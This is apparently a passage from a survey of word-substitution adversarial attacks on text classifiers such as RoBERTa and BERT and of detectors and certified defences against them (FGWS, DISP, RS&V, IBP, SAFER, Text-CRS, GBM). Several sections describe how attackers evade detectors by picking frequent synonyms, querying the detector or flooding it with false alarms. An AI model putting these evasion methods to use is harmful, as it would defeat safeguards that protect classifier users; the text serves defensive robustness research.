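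In the paper's main example, RoBERTa labels "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. PWWS changes "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", a synonym for the wrong sense of "sweet", and RoBERTa then labels the sentence negative with 56.3% confidence. Both new words are rare, and their most frequent neighbours are "smart" and "sweet", so FGWS restores the original sentence. Confidence in "negative" falls by about 56 points, enough for FGWS to flag the input as an attack, and the restored sentence also gets the correct label.

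FGWS can undo an attack without recovering the original word. When the genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the predicted label went back to negative.

FGWS does have to flag the replacement word as rare, though. In one IMDb review, the genetic attack changed only "old" to "ancient", which flipped the label from negative to positive with 53.5% confidence. "Ancient" is about twenty times rarer than "old", but it still occurs roughly 160 times in the training reviews. FGWS didn't replace it, presumably because its frequency was above δ. FGWS has no access to the original word, so it can only test whether a word is rare in itself, and it can miss a replacement that is much rarer than the original but still fairly common.

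### Results against RoBERTa, and the comparison with DISP

The main competitor was DISP, a learned detector introduced in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). DISP uses two BERT models. The first is trained on sample attacks and predicts whether each word has been altered. The second blanks out each suspicious word and uses the two words on either side to estimate the vector of the word that belongs there. DISP then inserts the word whose vector is nearest to that estimate.

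The next table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the attacked texts before and after each method rewrote them. It also shows the true positive rate (the share of successful attacks detected) and the F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The false positive rate (the share of unaltered texts flagged) was about the same for both methods, at 9.3% for FGWS and 9.4% for DISP on IMDb, and 11.4% and 11.9% respectively on SST-2.

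| Data and attack | Accuracy under attack | After DISP | After FGWS | Detected by DISP | Detected by FGWS | F1, DISP | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, simple attack | 41.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 92.0% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| IMDb, genetic | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 70.4% | 81.5% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 66.2% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 57.2% | 57.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
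| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 59.6% | 65.6% | 69.6% | 74.2% |

The paper's headline F1 of 91.4% is for the simple attack, which was also used to tune δ. Against the two stronger attacks, FGWS scored 82% to 85% on IMDb and 68% to 74% on SST-2. Its largest lead over DISP, 13 points of F1, was on random synonym swaps. Against the stronger attacks, it led by about seven points on IMDb and by zero to five on SST-2. This is still a good result, since FGWS uses word counts and a synonym list while DISP uses two neural networks.

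DISP does cover more kinds of change. Zhou and colleagues trained it on inserted, deleted and swapped letters as well as replaced words, and on SST-2 it detected the misspelled words with F1 scores of 89% to 93%. It did much worse at detecting words replaced with one of their ten nearest neighbours, with F1 scores of 51% on SST-2 and 20% on IMDb.

A further test shows that using word frequency helps more than simply replacing unfamiliar words. On IMDb, PWWS cut a CNN's accuracy to 10.2%. Replacing every word unseen in training with a randomly chosen neighbour raised accuracy to 27.4%, while FGWS raised it to 70.2%.

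FGWS lowers accuracy on clean text only slightly. When Mozes and colleagues rewrote all the unaltered texts with it, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2.

### What a 9.3% false positive rate means in use

Half the texts in these tests were attacks, so if a detector catches 76.4% of attacks and flags 9.3% of clean texts, 89% of the texts it flags are attacks. Few real systems receive nearly that high a proportion of attacks, so a larger proportion of the detector's alarms would be false in most real use.

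Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, and FGWS flags about 76 of them. It also flags 9.3% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is about 9,291. The share of alarms that are real is

76.4 / (76.4 + 9,290.7) ≈ 0.8%.

A moderator would have to read about 123 flagged texts to find one attack. For half of the flagged texts to be attacks at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.08%, or one clean text in 1,300.

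Raising γ helps, but not nearly enough. At false positive rates of 1% and 5%, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of the attacks on IMDb, depending on the attack and the threshold. Even if it detected every attack with a 1% false positive rate, only 9% of alarms would be real. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, saw a milder version of this effect in their data. When attacks made up about a tenth of the texts instead of half, the F1 score of FGWS against one attack fell from 80.6% to 60.1%, although FGWS detected almost the same share of attacks.

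Many of the false alarms come from rare but ordinary words. One reviewer wrote that they "wholeheartedly recommend" a concert DVD and mentioned a cancelled show in Munich. FGWS changed "wholeheartedly" to "disagree", "munich" to "germany" and "logistics" to "transport", and the label went from positive at 99.4% to negative at 50.1%. "Disagree" probably came from GloVe, whose neighbours include words with opposite meanings. In another false alarm, FGWS changed the name of the skateboarder Tony Hawk to "kevin pitch" and "techno" to "music".

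FGWS flags a text only if replacing its rare words lowers the classifier's confidence. When it changed "plotless" to "unwatchable" in a negative review, the classifier still rated the review negative with 99.9% confidence, so FGWS didn't flag it. But the word counts come from the classifier's training data, so people who write about subjects missing from that data, or who use unusual vocabulary, would probably set off more false alarms than others.

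These problems make FGWS less useful as an alarm for human moderators, but they matter much less if it corrects labels automatically. If the system adopts the rewritten copy's label whenever it flags a text, nobody has to read 123 texts, and the harm should be close to the small loss of clean accuracy above.

### Attackers who avoid rare words

An attacker who knows about FGWS can choose replacements that are as common as the originals. Mozes and colleagues limited attacks to equally frequent words in a preliminary experiment. The attacks became substantially weaker because they had fewer candidates, which fits the finding that most synonyms of common words are rare. The paper gives no figures for this test and leaves open whether FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeed.

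Attackers also don't need to match the frequency of the original word. "Ancient" is far rarer than "old" and still evaded detection. A substitute only has to stay above the frequency threshold δ, or be a rare word whose common neighbours don't restore the original label.

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, ran the more realistic test, in which the attacker could query the classifier and the detector together. They used a CNN on AG's News. PWWS reduced the undefended CNN's accuracy to 37.1%. With FGWS in place, accuracy was 75.8% if the attacker was unaware of the detector and 45.4% if the attacker could query it. The other attacks gave similar results, with accuracy under FGWS between 42.7% and 50.9%. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks succeeded by using frequent words. Most of the protection disappeared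 when the attacker could query the detector, which is the strongest evidence against relying on FGWS.

Their own detector, Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V), does not use word rarity to detect attacks. It assumes that the replaced words in an attack mislead the classifier only in combination, so changing some of them should undo the attack. RS&V makes 25 copies of the text and replaces 60% of the words in each (80% for IMDb) with random synonyms from WordNet and the counter-fitted vectors, leaving the most common words alone. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each label over all the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's label for the input text, RS&V flags the text as an attack and returns the highest-scoring label.

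Against attackers unaware of the detector, RS&V had an average F1 of 96.5% for BERT on IMDb, compared with 91.8% for FGWS. It needed 25 extra runs of the classifier per text instead of one. When PWWS could query the detector, the CNN on AG's News kept 81.4% accuracy with RS&V. As with RSE, some of that robustness may come from randomness that disrupts the attack's search, which is how Wang, Xiong and He explain the result.

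Some attacks leave fewer rare words even though they weren't designed to evade FGWS. Yoo and colleagues tested two of them: BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with much stricter limits on how far the meaning may change. They also introduced a detector, robust density estimation (RDE), which records where training texts normally lie among the classifier's internal vectors and flags texts that fall in unusual places.

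The next table gives their AUC for BERT on IMDb. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Attack | Attempts that succeeded | AUC, FGWS | AUC, RDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 97% | 90.8% | 95.2% |
| TextFooler | 99% | 87.1% | 97.7% |
| TF-adj | 11% | 78.4% | 98.7% |
| BAE | 64% | 70.9% | 96.9% |

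FGWS did worst on the two subtler attacks, even though Yoo and colleagues tuned δ separately on samples of each attack. The second column partly supports Mozes and colleagues, since the attacks that are harder for FGWS to detect also fail more often. But BAE still cut BERT's accuracy from 91.9% to 34%, so an attacker can accept a lower success rate and still be dangerous. FGWS did best against PWWS. On SST-2, it caught 79.9% of PWWS attacks on BERT with 10% false positives, while RDE caught 54.3%.

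### Newer detectors, and false alarms on purpose

Later work has mostly replaced word counts with measurements of how a model reacts to changes in the text. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blank out each word in turn, let a language model fill the gap and count how often the classifier's label changes. In their tests, the F1 score of FGWS depended heavily on the classifier. On IMDb, FGWS scored 90.5% for a CNN under PWWS, slightly above the new method's 90.3%. For an LSTM under TextFooler, it scored 64.4%, compared with 91.8% for the new method. They left FGWS out of the tests on misspellings because it often can't find synonyms for a misspelled word.

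*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) blanks out important words and measures how far the model's internal vector for the whole text moves. The vector moved about 1.9 times as far for attacked texts as for clean ones, and the ratio was nearly the same when the words were chosen at random. This suggests that an attack leaves the whole text in an unstable position, which a search for individual rare words can't detect.

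The closest successor to FGWS is *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which also changes suspicious words and checks whether the classifier's confidence moves. It finds these words with ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped in, so even a common word can look suspicious if it doesn't suit its sentence. RTD-Guard then blanks out the five most suspicious words. On IMDb its AUC was 98.1% against BAE and 98.0% against PWWS. It processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds and FGWS took 78, so using a word list no longer makes FGWS the faster method. However, the attacked texts came from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, which was built by attacking an undefended BERT. The scores don't measure how well RTD-Guard would detect attacks from someone who could query it.

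Attackers may also want a detector to raise alarms. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes an attack that adds words to a text until the detector flags it, while keeping the classifier's label correct. The moderator then sees repeated alarms on correctly classified texts and stops trusting the detector. These alarms aren't strictly false, since somebody did tamper with the text, but they still waste the moderator's time.

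The share of texts that FGWS correctly left unflagged fell by 62 points on average, compared with 39 for each of the other two detectors that Rusert tested. For RoBERTa on IMDb, it fell from about 92% to 21.6%. Three people who saw the texts and both outputs agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of PWWS texts and 41% of RedHerring texts.

Rusert's simple remedy is to ignore an alarm when the classifier is very confident. Ordinary attacks tend to stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves confidence low. With a confidence cut-off of about 90% on AG's News, the share of RedHerring texts that FGWS handled correctly rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but its detection of PWWS attacks fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

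But an attacker can also keep swapping words after the label has flipped. Yoo and colleagues tested versions of TextFooler and PWWS that continue until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label. FGWS detected these slightly better than the standard versions, probably because the extra swaps add more rare words. Rusert's remedy would make the system ignore those detections.

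## Guarantees over a synonym list: interval bounds and SAFER

A detector's score applies only to the attacks it was tested on, and an attacker with a new tactic can lower it. A proof of robustness covers every text that a given synonym list allows, however the attacker searches for it.

Nobody can test all those texts. With the synonym list that Jia and colleagues used, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ versions, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹. A computer that classified a billion texts a second would need about 300 trillion years to classify every version of the median review. The methods below instead calculate a limit on how far all the swaps together can move the model's output. If the label stays the same at that limit, no combination of swaps can change it.

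### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof about one text, one model and one synonym table. Write S_adv(x) for the set of all texts made by keeping each word of x or replacing it with a listed synonym. A model f has a certificate for x if

f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S_adv(x),

where y is the correct label.

The proof covers only listed swaps and assumes that the listed words are synonyms. If the list pairs "expensive" with "afford", as the counter-fitted vectors do, a certificate over that pair proves that swapping the words doesn't change the model's prediction, even though the difference in meaning should affect it.

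When a system is in use, the correct label is unknown, so a certificate proves only that the prediction is stable. Even a classifier that labels every review positive would be stable on every text, and its certified accuracy on IMDB, where half the reviews are positive, would be 50%.

A deployed system may also receive a text that an attacker has already altered. A certificate for the altered text still helps if the table is symmetric, meaning that if it lists b as a synonym of a, it also lists a as a synonym of b. The original is then one of the versions the certificate covers, so the model must give it the same label. Capped lists of nearest neighbours, like the one SEM uses, are often not symmetric.

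### Boxes around synonyms

Interval bound propagation (IBP) comes from research on image classifiers. Jia and colleagues adapted it to text in 2019, as did Po-Sen Huang and colleagues, whose version covered character changes as well as synonyms.

Jia and colleagues start from the counter-fitted neighbours used in the 2018 genetic attack, but they allow only neighbours of the original word, so an attacker can't follow a chain of synonyms. In the tests, a language model also rules out swaps that make the text implausible, but training covers all the neighbours.

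A neural network turns each word into a vector. IBP draws a box around the vectors of a word and its listed synonyms. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among these words to the largest. For each layer of the network, IBP then calculates the lowest and highest value that each output could take if the layer's inputs lay anywhere in their ranges.

Suppose a review consists of the word "terrible", whose listed synonyms are "awful" and "horrific", and each word vector has two coordinates, a and b. One linear layer computes z = 2a − b + 0.5, and the model labels the review negative if z is above zero.

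| Word | a | b | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| awful | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| horrific | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The box runs from 0.6 to 1.2 in a and from 0.2 to 1.4 in b. Because a has a positive weight and b a negative one, z is lowest where a is smallest and b is largest:

2 × 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 0.3.

It is highest at the opposite corner:

2 × 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.7.

The whole range is above zero, so the review has a certificate.

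The range is wider than it needs to be. The three words score between 1.5 and 2.0, but the lower bound of 0.3 comes from the corner (0.6, 1.4), where there is no word. If the constant in the layer were 0 instead of 0.5, the words would score between 1.0 and 1.5 and the model would still label them all negative. But the calculated range would run from −0.2 to 2.2, so IBP could not certify the review.

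The same calculation works for any linear layer. The output at the centre of the box is μ. Each side's width is multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, and r is half the sum of these products. The output lies between μ − r and μ + r. In the example, μ = 1.5 and r = 1.2. A review of 200 words has 200 boxes, so the work grows with the length of the text rather than the number of combinations.

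Other layers need their own rules. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero, never falls as its input rises, so IBP only has to apply it to the two ends of the range. LSTMs multiply pairs of values, and the smallest and largest products always come from multiplying the ends of the two ranges. For example, ranges of −1 to 2 and 3 to 4 give the products −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the result lies between −4 and 8. Jia and colleagues worked out this rule and another for softmax, extending IBP to models that use attention, a mechanism for weighing words against each other.

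Each rule treats the inputs as if they could all take their worst values at once, even if no real combination of words produces those values. The excess width of the intervals therefore tends to grow from layer to layer.

### Training on the worst case

For a normally trained CNN, the ranges are so wide that IBP certified only 0.1% of IMDB reviews. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow. At the last layer, IBP gives an upper limit u on the loss (the error score that training reduces) over all combinations of swaps. Training minimises

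(1 − κ) × normal loss + κ × u,

where κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case counts. Training begins with κ at 0 and each box shrunk to a point, and increases both gradually. With full-size boxes from the start, the CNN's certified accuracy was five points lower.

Training also adjusts a small layer that transforms the fixed GloVe vectors before IBP computes any boxes. The layer learns to place synonyms so that a box fits closely around them. Without this learned transformation, no CNN got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews.

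The table gives results for 1,000 IMDB reviews. Data augmentation means training on each review plus four randomly altered versions of it. The bag-of-words model averages word vectors regardless of their order.

| Model and training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN, data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN, IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
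| Bag of words, IBP | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM, IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

No combination of substitutions from the list can push the IBP-trained CNN's accuracy on these reviews below 74.2%. The genetic attack brought it to within 0.8 points of that bound. For the CNN trained with data augmentation, worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. The LSTM did worst of the three IBP-trained models, probably because it processes a review word by word and the excess width of the intervals accumulates with each word.

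IBP training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The model scored only 86% on its own training reviews, and making the network deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. Clean accuracy can fall much further on other tasks. Bouri and Saoud report that IBP lowered it on the ten-topic Yahoo! Answers dataset from 72.6% to 63.1% for a CNN and from 74.7% to 54.3% for a Bi-LSTM.

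On natural language inference, IBP training raised a bag-of-words model's accuracy under attack from 40.5% to 75.0%, with 72.7% certified, and lowered its clean accuracy from 83% to 79%. These certificates are less reliable than those for film reviews, since swapping a single word is more likely to change the correct answer.

The genetic attack still succeeded mostly on reviews where the IBP-trained CNN was already unsure. The CNN had more than 70% confidence in the correct label for only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN. Errors that required more than a couple of word swaps almost disappeared, as one would hope from training that covers all combinations of swaps.

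IBP training takes two to four times as long as normal training, but computing the certificates is fast. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over 3 hours.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is limited mainly by the size and type of model. The intervals it computes are wider than necessary, and the excess accumulates across the layers of a deep network. This form of IBP also needs one vector for each whole word, but BERT splits less common words into pieces.

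Two later methods, Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE, 2020) and Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC, 2021), train on a tighter region than the box. They use the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, which is the set of all weighted averages of their vectors. In the example above, the hull is the triangle between the three words, and it excludes the empty corner that produced the poor lower bound. DNE trains on random points from the hull, while ASCC searches for points that raise the loss and favours those close to an actual word. Neither calculates a bound over the whole hull, so neither gives a certificate. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison of CNNs on IMDB, ASCC had an accuracy of 84.8% on clean text and 74.0% under PWWS, compared with 81.7% and 75.9% for IBP.

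### SAFER: certifying a vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) obtains certificates without using the model's internals. It makes many copies of a text, replaces the words in each copy with random synonyms, has the classifier label all the copies and returns the most common label. Random Substitution Encoding, described earlier, also uses random synonyms, but SAFER has a theorem that bounds how far an attacker can shift the vote.

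SAFER uses two sets for each word x. The synonym set Sₓ contains the words an attacker may substitute for x, which are those whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the vector for x. The perturbation set Pₓ, usually larger, contains the words that SAFER itself may substitute for x. To build it, SAFER collects every word that a chain of synonyms connects to x and keeps the K most similar to x, where K is normally 100. Long chains cause fewer problems here than in a scheme that gives all connected words the same code, because "good" and "terrible" can have different sets of 100 even if a chain connects them.

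Suppose an attacker replaces x with x′, and the two perturbation sets have 90 of their 100 words in common. Nine times out of ten, the word that SAFER draws for x could equally have come from the set for x′. The swap can therefore affect at most a tenth of the vote. The theorem uses the worst such overlap for each word:

qₓ = the smallest value of |Pₓ ∩ Pₓ′| / |Pₓ| over all x′ in Sₓ.

If the attacker may change up to R words of a text X, SAFER multiplies the R smallest overlaps and subtracts the product from 1:

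q_X = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R).

Let g(X, c) be the share of all possible copies of X that the classifier labels c. For every text X′ that the attacker can make and every label c,

|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X.

In the worst case, the correct label y loses q_X and the runner-up y_B gains q_X. SAFER therefore certifies the text if

g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) − 2q_X > 0.

Suppose the correct label gets 0.8 of the vote and the only other label gets 0.2, so the lead is 0.6. The text has three words, with overlaps of 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Their product is 0.855, so q_X = 0.145. Subtracting twice that from 0.6 leaves 0.31. Because this is positive, the text has a certificate. Even in the worst case, the correct label would win by 0.655 to 0.345.

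With five words that each have an overlap of 0.9, the product falls to about 0.59 and q_X rises to about 0.41. Twice q_X is about 0.82, which is more than the lead of 0.6, so SAFER can't certify the text. An attack may still be impossible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Long texts therefore need very high overlaps. If an attacker can change 50 words of a review and the vote is unanimous, the product of the overlaps must still be above 0.5, which requires an average overlap of about 98.6%. Many words have an overlap of 100%, because when a chain of synonyms connects fewer than K words, each word's perturbation set is the whole group, and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. SAFER gives these words the same protection as a shared code.

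The theorem assumes that the synonym table is symmetric and that a word and its synonyms have perturbation sets of equal size. Ye and colleagues also prove that a tighter bound would require more information about the model than the vote shares. For any pair of shares, they can construct a classifier for which an attacker achieves the full shift.

In practice, SAFER estimates the shares from 5,000 random copies. To allow for sampling error, it requires the estimated margin with two labels to exceed about 0.05 instead of zero. This keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a given text to at most 1%. An IBP certificate doesn't have this risk, but computing it requires access to the network's weights.

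### SAFER's results and the choice of K

Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on randomly substituted texts and let the attacker change every word at once. On IMDB, SAFER's certified accuracy was 81.16% with a CNN, 82.03% with a CNN that reads individual characters, and 87.35% with BERT. With the same synonym table, the IBP methods of Jia's and Huang's teams reached 79.74% and 78.74%. Both are higher than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported with a different list, so certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare.

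The BERT result was the main advance in 2020, because the IBP methods could not handle BERT. An undefended BERT had an accuracy of 91% on clean text and 20.1% under TextFooler. SAFER's accuracy is at least 87.35% against any attacker who uses only its synonym table, but TextFooler normally uses its own candidates, so this bound does not normally cover it. The next section describes what happens when the lists differ.

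On Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, SAFER with a CNN certified 24.92% of texts, compared with 14.00% and 12.36% for the two IBP methods. This is a large improvement but still a poor result, because a model that gave every review the same label would have a certified accuracy of 20% if the five labels were equally common. Ye and colleagues report no clean accuracy for Amazon, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the task and how much from the proof.

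The number K controls a trade-off, shown here for the CNN on IMDB:

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.9 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.2 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.9 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.4 |

Larger perturbation sets tend to overlap more, which makes the vote harder to shift. They also contain words further from the original word, so the copies lose more of the text's meaning. At K = 1,000, the model is almost as accurate on the worst permitted text as on the original, but it misclassifies a third of the original texts. At K = 100, the CNN's clean accuracy is 88%, compared with the 81% that Jia and colleagues reported for their IBP-trained CNN.

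### Text-CRS: likelier synonyms and more kinds of change

SAFER draws every word in a perturbation set with equal probability. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) object in *Text-CRS* that some synonyms are much closer to the original word than others. Text-CRS ranks each word's synonyms by similarity, and the probability of drawing a synonym falls step by step down the ranking. When replacing "good", for example, it draws "excellent" more often than "admirable" because "excellent" is closer to "good".

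Text-CRS certificates have a different form too. Each one gives a radius, which works as a budget for the attacker. Replacing a word with its closest synonym costs one step, using its second closest costs two, and the label is safe as long as the total stays within the radius. If p and p′ are the vote shares of the top two labels, the radius is the larger of

ln(p / p′) / (2ε)  and  −ln(1 − p + p′) / ε,

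where ε is 5 divided by the number of synonyms.

With 50 synonyms per word and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the two formulas give 6.9 and 9.2. The attacker could replace nine words with their closest synonyms, or three words with their third closest, without changing the label. With 250 synonyms and a nearly unanimous vote of 0.99 to 0.01, the radius is about 196. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so even this radius is less than one step per word.

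Text-CRS also certifies texts against word reordering, deletion and insertion, which a synonym list can't describe. For reordering, it shuffles words within groups before each vote. For deletion, it shuffles the words and removes some at random. For insertion, it shuffles them and adds random noise to their vectors. The insertion certificate covers only added words that change the model's input vectors by a limited amount.

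The table shows the best certified accuracy for each kind of change on IMDB, from 500 reviews.

| Model | Clean accuracy, undefended | Synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 86.17% | 84.0% | 88.8% | 82.2% | 86.0% |
| BERT | 91.52% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The reordering figures are higher than the clean accuracy of undefended models, which is possible because the certified models were trained differently and the sample was small. These figures also use a definition of certified accuracy that sets no minimum radius. As the required radius grows, certified accuracy declines and then drops abruptly to zero. SAFER's figures, by contrast, cover changes to every word.

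Text-CRS did better against synonym swaps than SAFER and CISS, another certified defence, in all but two of the settings Zhang and colleagues tested, often by only a few points. SAFER led 82.8% to 82.6% for an LSTM on Amazon reviews with the least noise, and CISS led 84.0% to 78.8% for BERT on IMDB with the most noise. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that Text-CRS beats both in every setting.

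In tests on texts from real attacks, Text-CRS also certified an average of 88.0% of the TextFooler texts and 77.1% of texts from an attack that deletes words. Those texts had fooled undefended models, so the attackers had not adapted to Text-CRS.

A certificate over reorderings can require a model to ignore changes in meaning. "The film is good, not bad" and "The film is bad, not good" contain the same words but have opposite meanings. Swapping "good" and "bad" moves each word two places, four in total, so any certificate with a radius above four would require the model to give both sentences the same label. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to check whether texts from a reordering attack still had a similar meaning, and its output was yes for only 53% to 63% of them, depending on the dataset.

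The largest model in these tests was the 12-layer version of BERT, and each certificate required running the model on 100,000 random copies of the text. Neither SAFER nor Text-CRS limits model size, but a larger model would need more compute for each run.

### Votes from a large language model

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, apply the same kind of vote to ChatGPT-3.5, which they could query but not inspect. A language model ranks the input's words by importance, and CluCERT keeps only the top ones. It then makes 1,000 copies, replacing random words in each with substitutes mainly from WordNet. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group and counts the answers.

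On average, the certificates covered changes to 3.51 words for news items, 1.58 for sentences from film reviews and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An older voting method, which blanks words out instead of replacing them, covered 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80. The certificates apply only to the shortened text, so they don't cover cases where changing a word in the full text also changes which words the ranking keeps.

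The certificates also depend on a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that reflects how stable the answers remain when substitutes fill the gaps. If each copy keeps half of the original words, a certificate against one changed word requires the leading answer to be ahead by more than γ. This is impossible at γ = 1, and at γ = 0.2 a lead of 0.6 to 0.4 falls just short.

CluCERT's proof also assumes that two texts with the same kept words receive the same substitutes everywhere else. WordNet doesn't ensure this, because it may list different substitutes for an attacker's word than for the original. SAFER measures that difference with the overlaps qₓ, but CluCERT has only γ to account for it, so its radii are less secure than SAFER's certificates.

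### Growth bounds: limiting how steeply the output can change

Bouri and Saoud return to the inside of the network. Their Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) method, from 2025, limits how strongly each output can react to each input coordinate. An entry M_ij of the matrix is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j, anywhere in the input space. If an attacker moves the inputs by δ, then

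change in output i ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ|.

In the earlier example, z = 2a − b + 0.5 has growth bounds of 2 for a and 1 for b. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" changes a by 0.2 and b by 0.9, so z can change by at most 2 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.3. Since z started at 2.0, it must stay above zero. The actual change is only 0.5, because the effects of a and b on z partly cancel out.

During training, GBM adds the sum of all the entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards gentler slopes. Unlike IBP training, this step needs no synonym list. The list is used only for a certificate, where it determines how large δ can be.

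On IMDB, a CNN trained with GBM had a clean accuracy of 90.2%, slightly above the 89.7% of a normally trained one. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 76.3%, about the same as IBP's 75.9%, without IBP's loss of clean accuracy. Training was also faster, with one pass through the data taking 25 seconds for a Bi-LSTM, compared with almost 5 minutes for IBP.

With BERT, GBM scored 90.6% on IMDB under the TextFooler attack, compared with 84.4% for Text-CRS. Here BERT supplies fixed word vectors to a smaller network, and the paper derives growth bounds only for CNN, LSTM and S4 layers (S4 is another type of sequence model). Changing one word can alter BERT's vectors for the whole text, and GBM doesn't bound the size of that change. The 90.6% is therefore a good result against one attack, but it doesn't guarantee that BERT is robust.

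Bouri and Saoud report that GBM reaches 84.3% accuracy on IMDB under PSO, an attack that takes its substitutes from HowNet, a database that breaks words into basic units of meaning. They call this figure "certified robust accuracy", but a stronger attack could lower it. The inequality above could in principle certify individual reviews, but the paper doesn't report how many it certifies. The number might be small, because the matrix assumes the steepest slope at every point and a review has hundreds of coordinates for each word.

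The 2026 extension by Bouri and colleagues, S-GBT, also limits how quickly the slopes themselves change. They present it as a tighter guarantee, with the bound

change in output i ≤ Σⱼ M_ij |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ T_ijk |δⱼ| |δₖ|,

where T limits the second derivatives. This is the GBM bound plus a term that can't be negative, so for the same network it is never tighter than GBM's. Any improvement has to come from the effect of the extra penalty on training.

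The reported improvement is also doubtful. For a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, S-GBT has a "certified" accuracy of 90.7%, 23.4 points above GBM's 67.3%. Like GBM's 84.3%, both figures are accuracies under the PSO attack. Like the Bi-LSTM's 88.0%, the 90.7% is a share of the texts the model classifies correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy is 63.3%, so it comes to about 57% of all texts. GBM's 67.3% appears to be a share of all sampled texts, which would put S-GBT about ten points behind GBM, the method it extends.

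## Two tests of synonym lists: an attacker with another list, and an audit of the entries

The certificates from SAFER and interval bounds cover only swaps on the defender's own list and assume that the listed words are synonyms. Researchers have tested what happens when an attacker uses a different list and checked how many of the entries are synonyms.

### When the attacker has a different list

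In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues object that nearly all certified defences assume the defender knows how the attacker finds synonyms. In their 2021 benchmark, attacks such as TextFooler chose substitutes from a word's nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, while the defences SAFER, DNE and ASCC trained on neighbours among plain GloVe vectors. BERT-Attack still took its candidates from BERT.

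All attacks kept to the benchmark's limits, including a maximum of 50 synonyms per word. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original on a sentence encoder. The cap on queries was 50 times the number of words in the text, or about 2,200 for an average news item. Li and colleagues chose 50 synonyms because longer lists hardly lowered BERT's accuracy further.

About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appear in the attackers' list, and for those words the attackers' list contains 73% of the defenders' synonyms. So the attackers had roughly half of the swaps that the defenders trained on. It would be more useful to a defender to know how many of the attackers' swaps the training covered, but these two figures don't show that.

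The next table shows BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler when each defence trained on the attackers' list and when it trained on the GloVe list.

| Defence | Trained on the attackers' list | Trained on the GloVe list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

Undefended BERT scored 19.1%. SAFER raised that score by 27.5 points with the attackers' list and by 12.7 points with the GloVe list. DNE and ASCC also lost more than half of their gains with the GloVe list. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 news items, so sampling error is about three points either way, far too small to explain drops of 11 to 16 points.

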